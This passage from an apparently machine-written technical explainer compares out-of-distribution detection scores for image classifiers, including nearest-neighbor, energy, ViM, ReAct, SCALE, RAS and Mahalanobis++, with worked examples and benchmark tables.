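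Sun and colleagues tested their network's activations for normality, and the test rejected the Gaussian assumption for every class. But with thousands of vectors per class, such a test can detect departures from normality too small to affect a detector, so the rejections alone don't show that the assumption harms detection.

### Why unit length matters

The Euclidean distance between two vectors depends on their lengths as well as their directions, and ID inputs tend to produce longer activation vectors than OOD inputs. Suppose an ID input has a vector of length 20, and its closest stored vector has the same length and points 37° away, so the distance between them is 12.7. Suppose an OOD input has a vector of length 5, and its closest stored vector has length 10 and points 60° away, so the distance is only 8.7. Scored by Euclidean distance, the OOD input would seem more likely to be ID than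 the actual ID input, even though its direction matches worse.

For vectors of length 1, the squared distance is 2 − 2cos θ, where θ is the angle between them, so the distance depends only on direction. The two distances become 0.63 and 1, which is the right order. On an ImageNet network, Sun and colleagues found that the detector accepted nearly every OOD image without scaling to unit length, and that scaling lowered the FPR95 by 61 percentage points, to about 38%.

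Scaling also discards each vector's length, so an input whose vector is unusual only in length gets an ordinary score. In the two-cluster example, (30, 0) would land on the same point as (3, 0).

### What k trades off

With k = 1, a single stray image in the reference set makes every input that resembles it look familiar, while with k = 10 it takes ten such images. But if k is too large, members of small groups look less familiar than they should. For example, when a class has only 30 reference images and k is 50, the 50th neighbor of every member belongs to another class.

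The same trade-off appears in the theory, which treats the score as an estimate of probability density. As *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction* (2025) puts it in general terms, the k nearest points tend to be far away where probability is low and close where it is high. For n stored vectors with m activations each, the estimated density is

p̂(z) = k / (c · n · r_k(z)^(m−1))

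where c is a constant. The exponent is m − 1 because vectors of length 1 lie on the surface of a sphere, which has one dimension fewer than the space around it. The error of this estimate has a bound with two terms, (k/n)^(1/(m−1)) and √(1/k). The first grows with k, because a larger neighborhood blurs local detail. The second shrinks, because more neighbors average out chance.

In high dimensions, the first term of the bound barely changes with k or the number of stored vectors. For CIFAR-10, with 50,000 stored vectors, 512 activations and k = 50, it is 0.987, and halving it would take 2⁵¹¹ times as much data, so the bound guarantees nothing useful at this size. Kamoi and Kobayashi found that the activations of a CIFAR-10 network vary mainly along a few directions, which is presumably why the score works anyway.

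The number of dimensions does seem to hurt the nearest-neighbor score with some networks. To find unknown objects on the road, Galesso, Argus and Brox (2022), in *Far Away in the Deep Space*, scored each location in street images by its average distance to the 3 closest of 100,000 stored vectors. On one benchmark of synthetic scenes, the average precision (the share of flagged locations that really are OOD, averaged over thresholds) was 46% with features from a transformer and 15% with features from a ResNet. A score computed from the ResNet's outputs reached 24%. Galesso et al. attribute part of the transformer's advantage to its attention heads, which split each vector into smaller parts.

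Researchers choose k by trial. Sun and colleagues tried values from 1 to 5,000 and settled on 50 for CIFAR-10, 200 for CIFAR-100 and 1,000 for ImageNet. In *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) found that 50 worked best for ImageNet with different networks. They point out that finding the best k requires a calibration dataset, which somewhat weakens the claim that the method needs no tuning.

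### When is distance the best possible score?

Sun and colleagues proved that applying a threshold to r_k is equivalent to applying one to the estimated probability that an input is ID. If the estimate were exact, no detector could do better. The proof relies on three assumptions:

- A fixed share of the test inputs is OOD.
- OOD inputs are spread evenly over every part of the feature space where the ID density is below some cutoff, and occur nowhere else.
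- The nearest-neighbor formula estimates the ID density well, which requires k to be large but still a tiny fraction of n.

The second assumption, that the OOD density is flat, matters most. The ideal score is the ratio of OOD density to ID density, and if the OOD density is flat, this ratio depends only on how rare the input is among ID data. The density of near-OOD inputs is not flat. Suppose the ID density is 0.2 at point A and 0.1 at point B, while the OOD density is 0.4 at A and 0.05 at B. The ratio is 2 at A and 0.5 at B, so the best detector would flag A first. A detector based on ID density alone would flag B first, however it estimates that density.

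### Storage and search

A ResNet-50 has 2,048 penultimate activations, so the nearest-neighbor score needs about 10.5 gigabytes to store the vectors for ImageNet's 1.28 million training images at four bytes per number. The Mahalanobis score needs one covariance matrix and a thousand class means, about 25 megabytes in total. *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring* (2026) lists memory as a limitation of nearest-neighbor methods and suggests approximate search to reduce the computation needed to compare each input with the stored vectors.

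Keeping fewer vectors saves memory and time. On ImageNet, Sun and colleagues measured 10.3 milliseconds per image with the full store and 7.0 with a random 1% of it, the same as for the softmax baseline. The FPR95 changed little, from 54.7% to 54.3%, when they also reduced k from 1,000 to 10 to suit the smaller store. Kim and Yoon also used a random 1% when they ran the method as a baseline in 2026.

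A random 1% of ImageNet leaves about 13 images per class, which could be too few for a class with several distinct appearances. Galesso and colleagues also tried a greedy selection within each category that aims to preserve the full store's nearest-neighbor distances.

### The 2022 comparison

Sun and colleagues compared the scores on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The table gives the FPR95 in percent for five OOD sets. The last two rows show results for a second ResNet-18 with contrastive training.

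| Score | SVHN | LSUN | iSUN | Textures | Places365 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 59.7 | 45.2 | 54.6 | 66.5 | 62.5 | 57.7 |
| Energy | 54.4 | 10.2 | 27.5 | 55.2 | 42.8 | 38.0 |
| Mahalanobis | 9.2 | 67.7 | 6.0 | 23.2 | 83.5 | 37.9 |
| Nearest neighbor | 28.0 | 18.5 | 24.7 | 26.7 | 47.8 | 29.2 |
| Mahalanobis, contrastive | 1.5 | 6.1 | 33.6 | 13.0 | 28.4 | 16.5 |
| Nearest neighbor, contrastive | 2.4 | 1.8 | 20.1 | 8.1 | 23.0 | 11.1 |

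Nearest neighbor had the best average of the first four, but Mahalanobis beat it on three of the five sets using the same network. Mahalanobis had a worse average because it performed very poorly on the other two. Its FPR95 ranged from 6.0% on iSUN to 83.5% on Places365, although both sets consist of photographs of scenes.

The ImageNet results from the same paper also depend on one OOD set. Without contrastive training, nearest neighbor had an average FPR95 of 54.7%, against 66.9% for MSP. The whole lead came from images of textures, where nearest neighbor's FPR95 was 10.9%. On the other three sets, it averaged 68.9%, slightly worse than MSP's 66.6%. These comparisons are now mainly of historical interest. A later study of 44 models found the opposite ranking of nearest neighbor and Mahalanobis.

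### Contrastive training

An ordinary classifier's training rewards it for giving the right class the highest logit, which it can do even if each class is spread widely across the feature space. Supervised contrastive training acts on the distances directly. For each image i in a batch and each other image p of the same class, the network minimises

loss(i, p) = −log( exp(zᵢ·zₚ/τ) / Σₐ exp(zᵢ·zₐ/τ) )

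The sum runs over all other images a in the batch, and zᵢ·zₚ is the cosine of the angle between the unit vectors zᵢ and zₚ. The constant τ, here 0.1, controls how sharply the loss responds to differences.

Suppose a batch contains one other image of the same class, with a cosine of 0.9, and two images of other classes, with cosines of 0.5 and 0. The fraction inside the logarithm is 0.98 and the loss is 0.02. If the cosine with the matching image drops to 0.6, the fraction falls to 0.73 and the loss rises to 0.31. Training therefore makes the feature vectors within each class point in similar directions and moves different classes further apart, which leaves more empty space for OOD inputs to land in.

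The loss applies to the output of a small extra network, which reduces the activations to 128 numbers. For detection, Sun and colleagues used the layer before that network, which worked better than the 128 numbers on every OOD set they tried for ImageNet.

Contrastive training lowered nearest neighbor's average FPR95 on CIFAR-10 from 29.2% to 11.1%, and Mahalanobis improved even more, so the choice of training mattered more than the choice of score. Near-OOD images remained difficult, though. With CIFAR-100 as the OOD data, nearest neighbor on the contrastive network still accepted 38.8% of the images as in-distribution.

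### Label-free detection with foundation models

The recipe's four steps use no class labels and work with any network that turns inputs into vectors, even one that wasn't trained on the ID data. Recent work often uses a frozen foundation model, which is a large network trained on broad data and used without further training for the task.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, stored the ImageNet features of DINOv2, an image model trained without labels. On OOD images from the same four sources that Sun and colleagues had used, the average FPR95 was about 28%, compared with 38% for the 2022 contrastive ResNet-50, which was trained on ImageNet itself. When Zhao and colleagues trained DINOv2 further on ImageNet, detection got worse on three of the four sets.

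The choice of frozen model can matter much more than the choice of score. Ding and colleagues tested the nearest-neighbor score on three models of similar size, again with ImageNet as the ID data. The average FPR95 was 77% with MAE (which learns by filling in hidden parts of images), 58% with DINO and 31% with its successor, DINOv2. Two other label-free scores on DINOv2 gave 32% and 35%.

They also tried to detect tumors in microscope images, with only healthy tissue in the reference set. Nearest neighbor had an AUROC of 0.88 with a model trained on tissue images and 0.61 with DINO, which was trained on everyday photographs.

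Results for near-OOD images are less settled. Zhao and colleagues report an average FPR95 of 8.9% for DINOv2 on two difficult sets, ImageNet-O and NINCO. Ding and colleagues measured 57.6% on ImageNet-O alone. These figures conflict, because if the average over two sets is 8.9%, neither set can exceed 17.8%. The 8.9% is also hard to reconcile with the 28% that Zhao and colleagues found on supposedly easier images.

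In *Domain Feature Collapse*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) separately tested two kinds of OOD image that such averages combine. They trained classifiers on narrow collections, such as satellite photographs, and left out a third of the classes. A satellite photograph of a forest then shows an unseen class from the same domain, while a handwritten digit comes from another domain. The table gives the share of ID images that each detector wrongly flagged when it caught 95% of the OOD images, averaged over ten collections.

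| Nearest-neighbor detector | Other domains | Unseen classes |
|---|---|---|
| Features of the trained ResNet-50 | 25.8% | 64.4% |
| Features of frozen DINOv2 | 0.9% | 79.7% |
| DINOv2 first, then the ResNet-50 | 2.5% | 64.3% |

The frozen model almost never confused domains, but it was worse than the trained classifier at detecting new classes. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) uses a simplified model to show how a trained classifier can miss a change of domain. In this model, only one direction in the input distinguishes the two classes, and training penalises large weights. The best linear network then ignores all other directions. An OOD input that differs from an ID input only in those directions produces the same activations, so both inputs are the same distance from every stored vector and get the same score for every k.

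The combined detector in the table first flags any image whose DINOv2 distance exceeds that of 99% of the training images, then passes the rest to the ResNet-50's detector. Outliers in the reference set can make the first step's threshold too high. In an eleventh collection, of rocks, outliers such as a marble countertop raised it so much that the combined detector flagged 52.5% of ID images in the test on other domains. Lowering the cutoff from 99% to 98% reduced this to 27.9%.

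Training without labels can also discard the features needed to detect OOD inputs. In *Can We Ignore Labels in Out of Distribution Detection?*, Yang, Yu and Desell (2025) used SimCLR, which trains a network to match two altered copies of the same image, and held out a quarter of the classes as OOD data. The nearest-neighbor score had an AUROC of 0.52 on unseen facial expressions and 0.53 on unseen car models, both close to chance, compared with 0.71 and 0.69 for an ordinary classifier's MSP.

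This is likely because SimCLR can match two copies of a photograph by recognising the face, without encoding its expression. The three researchers proved that detection must fail if the training task and the class labels depend on independent features and the network keeps only what the task requires. Real networks rarely discard everything else, and the AUROC on unseen foods was somewhat better, at 0.61.

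Larger foundation models seem to reduce the problem, at least for everyday photographs. Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, tested three sizes of DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, on near-OOD images for a 200-class version of ImageNet. The AUROC of a single Gaussian fitted without labels rose from 0.71 with the smallest model to 0.89 with the largest. The AUROC of a more elaborate score, based on the local shape of the data's distribution, rose from 0.61 to 0.88. They did not test nearest neighbor, but the result suggests a local score may have little advantage over a single Gaussian when the features are good enough.

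## How does the energy score work?

The energy score needs neither stored activations nor a covariance matrix, because it uses only the logits. For an input x with logits f₁ … f_K, Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, define the score as

E(x) = −log( exp(f₁) + … + exp(f_K) )

The sum inside the logarithm is the denominator of the softmax. Higher energy means a more unusual input, so the energy can be used as the score without changing its sign. For the handwritten seven, whose exponentials sum to about 431, the energy is −6.07. The formula works for any network that outputs logits, including a language model, whose logits are its next-token scores.

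The largest logit, f_max, mostly determines the energy. The sum of exponentials is at least exp(f_max) and at most K times that, so the energy lies between −f_max − log K and −f_max. With ten classes, log K is only about 2.3. An energy detector therefore flags roughly the inputs where no class gets a high logit.

### What the softmax discards

The MSP is exp(f_max) divided by the same sum. Taking logarithms gives

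log MSP = f_max + E(x)

The log of the MSP is thus the energy plus the top logit, and adding the top logit removes any information about the overall level of the logits. Suppose one input has logits (10, 2, 1) and another has (4, −4, −5). Each logit of the second is 6 lower, so the differences between logits are the same and the softmax gives both inputs a top probability of 99.95%. Their energies, however, are about −10 and −4.

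Liu and colleagues give an example from a CIFAR-10 classifier, in which a CIFAR-10 image and a house number from SVHN had softmax confidences of 1.0 and 0.99 but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

The energy score can rate an input as familiar even when the classifier can't choose between classes. Three tied logits of 10 give an energy of −11.1, which makes the input look more familiar than one with logits (10, 2, 1), although the classifier can only guess between the three classes. This is a drawback if the aim is to predict errors.

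The full formula also has a temperature T, which divides the logits before the exponential and multiplies the logarithm. At a very small T, the energy approaches −f_max. At a very large T, it ranks inputs by their average logit, which is a poor indicator of whether any class fits. In tests from T = 1 to T = 1,000, detection got worse as T rose, so Liu and colleagues recommend T = 1, which removes the need to tune T.

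### The 2020 results

The original experiments used a WideResNet, a standard image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10. Each cell gives the result for MSP and then for energy.

| OOD images | FPR95 (%) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| iSUN | 56.0 → 33.7 | 0.898 → 0.926 |
| Places365 | 59.5 → 40.1 | 0.882 → 0.899 |
| Textures | 59.3 → 52.8 | 0.885 → 0.852 |
| SVHN | 48.5 → 35.6 | 0.919 → 0.910 |
| LSUN, cropped | 30.8 → 8.3 | 0.957 → 0.984 |
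| LSUN, resized | 52.2 → 27.6 | 0.914 → 0.942 |
| Average | 51.0 → 33.0 | 0.909 → 0.919 |

The average FPR95 fell by 18 percentage points, but the average AUROC barely changed. On Textures and SVHN, energy improved the FPR95 but worsened the AUROC, so it must have separated those images from CIFAR-10 less well than MSP did at some other thresholds. A designer who needs a false-alarm rate below 5% can't assume that energy is the better choice.

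On the same network, the Mahalanobis score had a higher average AUROC (0.933) but a slightly worse FPR95 (37.1%). Lafon, Rambour and Thome (2024), in *Energy Correction Model in the Feature Space for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found a similar pattern with a ResNet-34. On CIFAR-10, energy cut the average FPR95 from 48.2% to 32.6% but raised the AUROC only from 0.912 to 0.918. On CIFAR-100, it hardly improved on MSP by either measure.

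### Training with an energy margin

Liu and colleagues also used energy as a training target. They took the finished classifier and trained it further on its original task, with a penalty for every ID image whose energy is above a margin m_in and every outlier whose energy is below a margin m_out:

penalty = max(0, E(x_in) − m_in)² + max(0, m_out − E(x_out))²

For CIFAR-10, the best margins were −23 for ID images and −5 for outliers. An ID image with an energy of −11.19, like the one in the pair above, has a penalty of 11.81², or about 139. An outlier with an energy of −7.11 has a penalty of 2.11², or about 4.5. Both penalties are zero once the ID image's energy falls to −23 and the outlier's rises to −5.

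The outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection scraped from the web, excluding images that also appear in CIFAR. Ten more passes over the training data lowered the average FPR95 from 33.0% to 3.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 73.6% to 47.6% on CIFAR-100, with little change in classification accuracy.

Most of that gain seems to come from the outliers. An older method, Outlier Exposure, uses the same images to train the softmax towards equal probabilities on outliers, and it reached 8.5% on CIFAR-10 without using energy. Even millions of web images don't cover every kind of OOD input. On CIFAR-100, the Mahalanobis score of the original network beat the energy-trained network on three of the six OOD sets. On resized LSUN images, for example, the FPR95 was 21.2% with the Mahalanobis score and 64.8% with the energy-trained network.

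Suitable outliers can be hard to find. Wu, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, point out that medical and industrial images look very different from public photographs, and that a scraped collection usually contains some ID images, which someone has to filter out. They instead transform the training images, for instance by rotating them or keeping only their edges, and train the network to give the transformed copies higher energy. But a rotated photo of a dog still shows a dog, so a detector trained this way may flag covariate shift as well as new classes.

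### Does energy track how common an input is?

The main theoretical argument for energy is that it matches the probability density of the inputs. Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, had shown how to read a density out of any classifier:

p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z

Z is the total of exp(−E) over all possible inputs, and dividing by it makes the density add up to one. Z is practically impossible to compute, but it is the same for every input, so it doesn't affect how inputs rank. From this, Liu and colleagues conclude that high energy means low likelihood, and that the energy score is "provably aligned" with the density of the inputs.

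The algebra is right, but the p(x) in it is a density defined by the network. One can turn almost any function of x into a density in the same way. Whether this density resembles that of the training data depends on what training does to the energy, and the usual classification loss does not constrain it. For an input with correct class y, the loss is

loss = −f_y + log( exp(f₁) + … + exp(f_K) )

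If we add a number c(x), which can differ for each input, to all of that input's logits, the first term of the loss falls by c(x) and the second rises by c(x). The loss, the softmax probabilities and the predictions therefore stay the same, but the energy falls by c(x). If c(x) equals the original energy E(x), every input's new energy is zero and the detector can't tell inputs apart. If c(x) = 2E(x), every energy changes sign, and an AUROC of 0.92 becomes 0.08.

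Grathwohl and colleagues had already noted this freedom, and their method depends on it. It can also cause problems in practice. In *Bounded and Uniform Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection for Graphs*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2024) studied networks that classify the nodes of a graph. The detector averages each node's energy with its neighbors', so a shifted node distorts the scores around it. They added one training penalty to keep the sum of the logits similar across nodes and another to do the same for the length of the logit vector. In one test on Cora, a citation network, the FPR95 fell from 73% to 26%. Both penalties were active, so this result does not show how much of the problem came from shifts.

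Why, then, does energy work on ordinary classifiers at all? Liu and colleagues offer a second argument, based on the gradient of the loss, which is sounder but shows less. A gradient step raises the correct class's logit in proportion to 1 − p_y and lowers every other logit in proportion to its probability. Suppose the probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the first class is correct. The logits then change by +0.3, −0.2 and −0.1 times the step size. Each logit affects the energy in proportion to its probability, so the energy changes by

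−(0.7 × 0.3 − 0.2 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 0.1) = −0.16

times the step size. If the third class is correct instead, the same calculation gives +0.44, so the energy rises. In general, a small step on the logits never raises the energy of an example that the network already classifies correctly. As most training examples end up in this group, training tends to push their energy down.

The argument does not cover inputs outside the training set. The network applies the same weights to every input, so a training step that lowers the energy of a cat photograph may also lower the energy of a photograph of a house number.

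The changes in the example also add up to zero (0.3 − 0.2 − 0.1), which helps to explain why arbitrary shifts are uncommon. The same cancellation applies to the last layer's weights, so plain gradient descent never changes the sum of the class weight vectors. Weight decay, a routine penalty on large weights, shrinks that sum towards zero. A network trained with both tends to have logits that sum to nearly zero. If the sum is exactly zero, the energy equals the average of log pₖ over all classes, so it is just another summary of the softmax probabilities, one that depends on how small the losing probabilities are. The near-zero sum is a result of the optimiser, which makes no reference to the density of the data.

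Fitting the density properly takes a second training term. Grathwohl and colleagues lowered the energy of the training images while raising the energy of images they sampled from the network's own density. This training is slow and sometimes unstable, and it produced a worse detector. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, the resulting density score had an AUROC of 0.67 on both SVHN and CIFAR-100, while Liu and colleagues report 0.91 and 0.87 for the energy of an ordinary classifier. Glow, a generative model trained only to fit the density of images, had an AUROC of 0.05 on SVHN, which means that it usually assigned a higher density to house numbers than to the kind of images it was trained on. The energy score is therefore probably not useful because it fits the density of the images well, but for some other reason.

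Estimating the density of the activations is more promising. Lafon and colleagues started with a Mahalanobis-style mixture of Gaussians over the penultimate activations and trained a small network to correct it. The corrected model had an average AUROC of 0.937 on CIFAR-10 and 0.819 on CIFAR-100, compared with 0.918 and 0.790 for the energy of the logits. But the uncorrected Gaussians reached 0.933 and 0.813, so the correction added little.

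### Directions that the last layer ignores

Energy depends on the activation vector h only through the logits, Wᵀh + b, where W is the last weight matrix and b is a vector of constants. Changing h in a direction that Wᵀ maps to zero doesn't change the energy. A ten-class network with 512 penultimate activations has at least 502 independent directions like this, so an image can be extremely unusual in all of them and still get an ordinary energy. Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbor scores are sensitive to these deviations, and Kamoi and Kobayashi found much of the far-OOD signal in directions that the classifier hardly uses.

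Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, add the missing information to the energy. They find the directions in which the training activations vary most and measure the length of the part of h that lies outside them, called the residual. The score is

ViM(x) = α · residual(x) + E(x)

The constant α puts the two terms on the same scale. It is the average top logit on the training data divided by the average residual. If these averages are 10 and 5, α is 2. An input with a residual of 5 and an energy of −10 then scores 2 × 5 − 10 = 0. With a residual of 8 and the same energy, it scores 6. The name ViM is short for virtual-logit matching, because α times the residual can also be described as the logit of an extra "none of these" class.

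The residual covers directions in which the training data vary little, which may not be exactly the directions that W ignores. The table gives AUROCs for BiT, a large ResNet trained on ImageNet.

| Score | OpenImage-O | Textures | iNaturalist | ImageNet-O | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| Residual alone | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.83 | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
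| ViM | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.91 |

Energy and the residual fail on different images, and their sum beats both on all four sets. The residual is most useful on Textures, where its length averaged 8.2, and least useful on iNaturalist's images of plants and animals, where its length averaged 4.7.

With a vision transformer, ViM improved much less on plain energy, with an average AUROC of 0.96 compared to 0.95. Vision transformers often have fewer activations than ImageNet has classes, in which case there may be no direction that W ignores. But this transformer was also trained on a much larger set of images, so the number of activations may not be the reason for the smaller improvement.

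Adding the residual can also make detection worse. Guglielmo and Masana (2026) tested ViM on the OpenOOD benchmark in *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*. Its AUROC on CIFAR-100 was 0.75, compared with 0.80 for energy alone. They lacked some of the training data and had to fit ViM's directions on evaluation images, which may have affected the result.

### Clipping the activations

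Other methods keep the energy formula but change the activations before computing the logits. Sun, Guo and Li (2021) noticed that OOD images tended to produce a few very large penultimate-layer activations in an ImageNet classifier. These alone can raise a logit and make the input look in-distribution. Their method, *ReAct*, caps every activation at a cutoff c, usually the 90th percentile of activations on ID data.

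Suppose the top class's logit is the sum of six activations. An ID image with six activations of 1 has a logit of 6, and so does an OOD image with one activation of 6 and five of 0. Capping each activation at c = 1 leaves the first logit at 6 and lowers the second to 1.

On ImageNet, clipping lowered the average FPR95 of a ResNet-50 from 58.4% to 31.4%. The rate fell from 55.7% to 20.4% on iNaturalist but only from 53.7% to 47.3% on textures. On CIFAR-10, the average fell by less than 3 percentage points.

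The choice of cutoff matters. The ImageNet average was 44.6% with a cutoff at the 99th percentile and 74.6% at the 65th, which was worse than with no clipping. Sun, Guo and Li chose the percentile using images of random noise, so they did not need realistic OOD data. However, clipping that works on one network may fail on another. When Wang and colleagues applied ReAct to RepVGG, a different convolutional network, its average AUROC was 0.49, compared with 0.76 for plain energy.

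### When activation scaling fails

Some later methods multiply the activations by a factor that depends on the input. One of them, SCALE, computes the sum of all the activations (Q) and the sum of those above a chosen percentile (Q_p), then multiplies the whole vector by exp(Q/Q_p). If Q_p is the sum of the largest two activations, the vectors (4, 3, 2, 1) and (8, 1, 0.5, 0.5) both have Q = 10, but Q_p is 7 for the first and 9 for the second, so the factors are 4.2 and 3.0. Scaling therefore lowers the energy more for inputs whose activations are spread evenly than for inputs dominated by a few large ones. ASH-S, an earlier method, uses the same factor but also sets the activations below the percentile to zero.

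This helps if ID inputs have more even activations than OOD inputs. In the theory behind SCALE, the condition is that the mean of the activations divided by their standard deviation is higher for ID than for OOD inputs. Guglielmo and Masana found that this condition failed in three of the four main OpenOOD setups. SCALE still beat plain energy in three of the four setups, with a percentile tuned on held-out OOD data.

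Negative activations are a more serious problem. A ReLU layer has none, so Q is never smaller than Q_p and the factor is always at least e. Many newer networks, including eight of the ten leading ImageNet models that Guglielmo and Masana list, use activation functions that allow negative values. For the activations (4, 3, −5, −4), Q is −2 and Q_p is 7, so the factor is 0.75 and the method shrinks a vector that it should enlarge. The scaling then depends on the size of the negative values, which has no clear link to familiarity.

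Their own method, ranked activation shift (RAS), makes the energy depend only on how an input's activations rank by size. It sorts the activations of each ID image from largest to smallest and averages the sorted lists into one profile. For a new input, it replaces the largest activation with the largest value in the profile, the second largest with the second, and so on. With a profile of (3, 1, 0), the activations (9, 0.2, 0.5) become (3, 0, 1). RAS has no percentile to tune. The table gives average AUROCs from their tests.

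| Score | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | ImageNet, ConvNeXt-B | ImageNet, ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| with ReAct | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| with ASH-S | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| with SCALE | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| with RAS | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.81 |

The last two networks have negative activations. ASH-S is among the best methods on the ResNet-50 but does far worse than chance on both of these networks, so it scores most OOD images as more familiar than ID ones. RAS is not far behind the best method in any column.

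The experiments also give reason to doubt that overly large activations are the problem. Guglielmo and Masana split RAS into a version that only lowers activations and one that only raises them. On ImageNet, each improved the average AUROC by about 2 points. On CIFAR-10, the largest activations of OOD images were weaker than those of ID images, the opposite of the pattern that motivated ReAct, which may be why clipping doesn't help there. The full method consistently narrowed the spread of energies within both the ID and the OOD group, so the two overlapped less.

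## Why does the same score do well on one network and badly on another?

SwinV2-B and ViT-B/16 are vision transformers trained first on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, and then on ImageNet itself. SwinV2-B classifies more accurately (87.1% against 84.5%), but the Mahalanobis score works much worse on it, with an FPR95 of 58.2% compared with 31.3% for ViT-B/16. The OOD images come from NINCO, a collection that Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein checked by hand for ImageNet objects (*In or Out?*, 2023).

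Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, traced much of this gap to the lengths of the activation vectors.

### Long and short activation vectors

If the vectors of a class followed a Gaussian distribution, they would have nearly the same length, because chance variations in many activations mostly cancel out. For example, with 1,024 independent activations of mean 0 and variance 1, the length averages about 32 with a standard deviation of 0.7. SwinV2-B has 1,024 activations, but its vector lengths vary far more than the fitted Gaussians predict, both within classes and between them.

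This matters because all classes share one covariance matrix. For example, suppose two equally common classes have standard deviations of 1 and 3 in a direction at right angles to both their means. If class A's vectors have length 10 and class B's have length 30, both classes spread over the same angle. The shared variance in this direction is (1 + 9)/2 = 5. An OOD input 3 units from A's mean is three of A's standard deviations away, but this adds only 9/5 = 1.8 to its squared distance, the same as for a member of B one standard deviation from B's mean. An OOD input three of B's standard deviations from B's mean adds 81/5 = 16.2. If we first divide every vector by its length, both classes have a standard deviation of about 0.1 and both OOD inputs add about 9.

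On SwinV2-B, short vectors got small distances whether the image was ID or OOD. Müller and Hein confirmed the effect by rescaling only the OOD vectors. The detector caught every OOD image when they doubled the lengths and none when they halved them, and it classified even a vector of zeros as ID.

The remedy, Mahalanobis++, divides each vector by its length before computing the class means, the covariance and the distances. In tests on 44 publicly available ImageNet classifiers with the five OOD sets of the OpenOOD benchmark, this scaling lowered the average FPR95 from 42.5% to 34.9%. The classifiers included convolutional networks and transformers of many sizes. Mahalanobis++ beat the plain score on 41 of the 44 networks and was the best of all the methods compared on 30. Scaling helped the relative Mahalanobis score less, lowering its average FPR95 from 41.8% to 38.9%.

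The table gives the FPR95 in percent on NINCO alone. The cosine score uses the angle between an input and each class.

| Network | Accuracy | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ | Cosine | Nearest neighbor | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SwinV2-B | 87.1 | 58.2 | 31.3 | 45.9 | 57.2 | 48.2 |
| ConvNeXtV2-L | 88.2 | 34.6 | 18.4 | 27.0 | 38.7 | 38.7 |
| ViT-B/16, "augreg" | 84.5 | 31.3 | 35.7 | 53.4 | 67.7 | 56.8 |
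| ViT-B/16, "augreg2" | 85.1 | 69.8 | 45.9 | 56.4 | 64.0 | 62.1 |
| ResNet-50, contrastive | 78.7 | 98.3 | 59.6 | 58.9 | 65.8 | 60.6 |
| Average of all 44 | 84.4 | 53.8 | 42.9 | 53.1 | 61.5 | 58.9 |

Cosine and nearest-neighbor scores also discard length, but they do worse on average than Mahalanobis++. Discarding length is therefore only part of what makes Mahalanobis++ work, and the rest probably comes from the covariance matrix.

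Scaling made results worse on three networks. Two are "augreg" vision transformers, trained with a carefully tuned mix of image augmentation and regularisation. Their vector lengths already vary about as little as a Gaussian predicts, so scaling had nothing to correct. The third is an ordinary ResNet-50. Scaling lowered its FPR95 from 75.5% to 65.4% on near-OOD images but raised it from 32.2% to 43.0% on far-OOD images.

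OOD inputs tended to have shorter vectors in the networks that Sun and colleagues studied, but in many of Müller and Hein's 44 networks, NINCO images have longer vectors than ImageNet images. Short vectors tend to come from artificial images with little variation, such as a plain black rectangle. This explains a failure that Bitterwolf and colleagues had found with 17 sets of simple synthetic images. On one ConvNeXt network, the plain Mahalanobis score accepted every all-black, all-white and all-grey image, which is worrying because a broken camera could produce such images. Müller and Hein treated each set as a test, which a detector failed if it accepted more than 10% of the images. Three of their networks failed 5, 10 and 14 of the 17 tests with the plain score, and none with Mahalanobis++.

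### Pretraining and fine-tuning

Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, compared foundation models at different stages of training. The table gives the average FPR95, in percent, for models of similar size on the same five OOD sets.

| Model | Training | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | ImageNet only | 45.7 | 45.0 |
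| ViT | ImageNet-21k only | 53.2 | 39.8 |
| ViT | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 35.7 | 37.6 |
| EVA-02 | without labels | 53.4 | 44.0 |
| EVA-02 | without labels, then ImageNet-21k | 56.5 | 36.7 |
| EVA-02 | without labels, then ImageNet | 37.6 | 40.3 |
| DINOv2 | without labels | 33.8 | 41.4 |

In these comparisons, fine-tuning on ImageNet, the ID data, improves the plain score by 16 to 18 percentage points and the relative score by only 2 to 4. This fits the 2021 results of Ren and colleagues, in which fine-tuning also removed most of the relative score's advantage. DINOv2 is an exception, since the plain score works well on it without fine-tuning and the relative score works worse.

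How a network is fine-tuned can matter as much as whether it is fine-tuned. The "augreg" and "augreg2" networks in the earlier table have the same architecture and started from the same pretrained weights, but they were fine-tuned with different learning rates and image alterations. Augreg2 is slightly more accurate, yet its FPR95 with the plain Mahalanobis score is 69.8%, compared with 31.3% for augreg.

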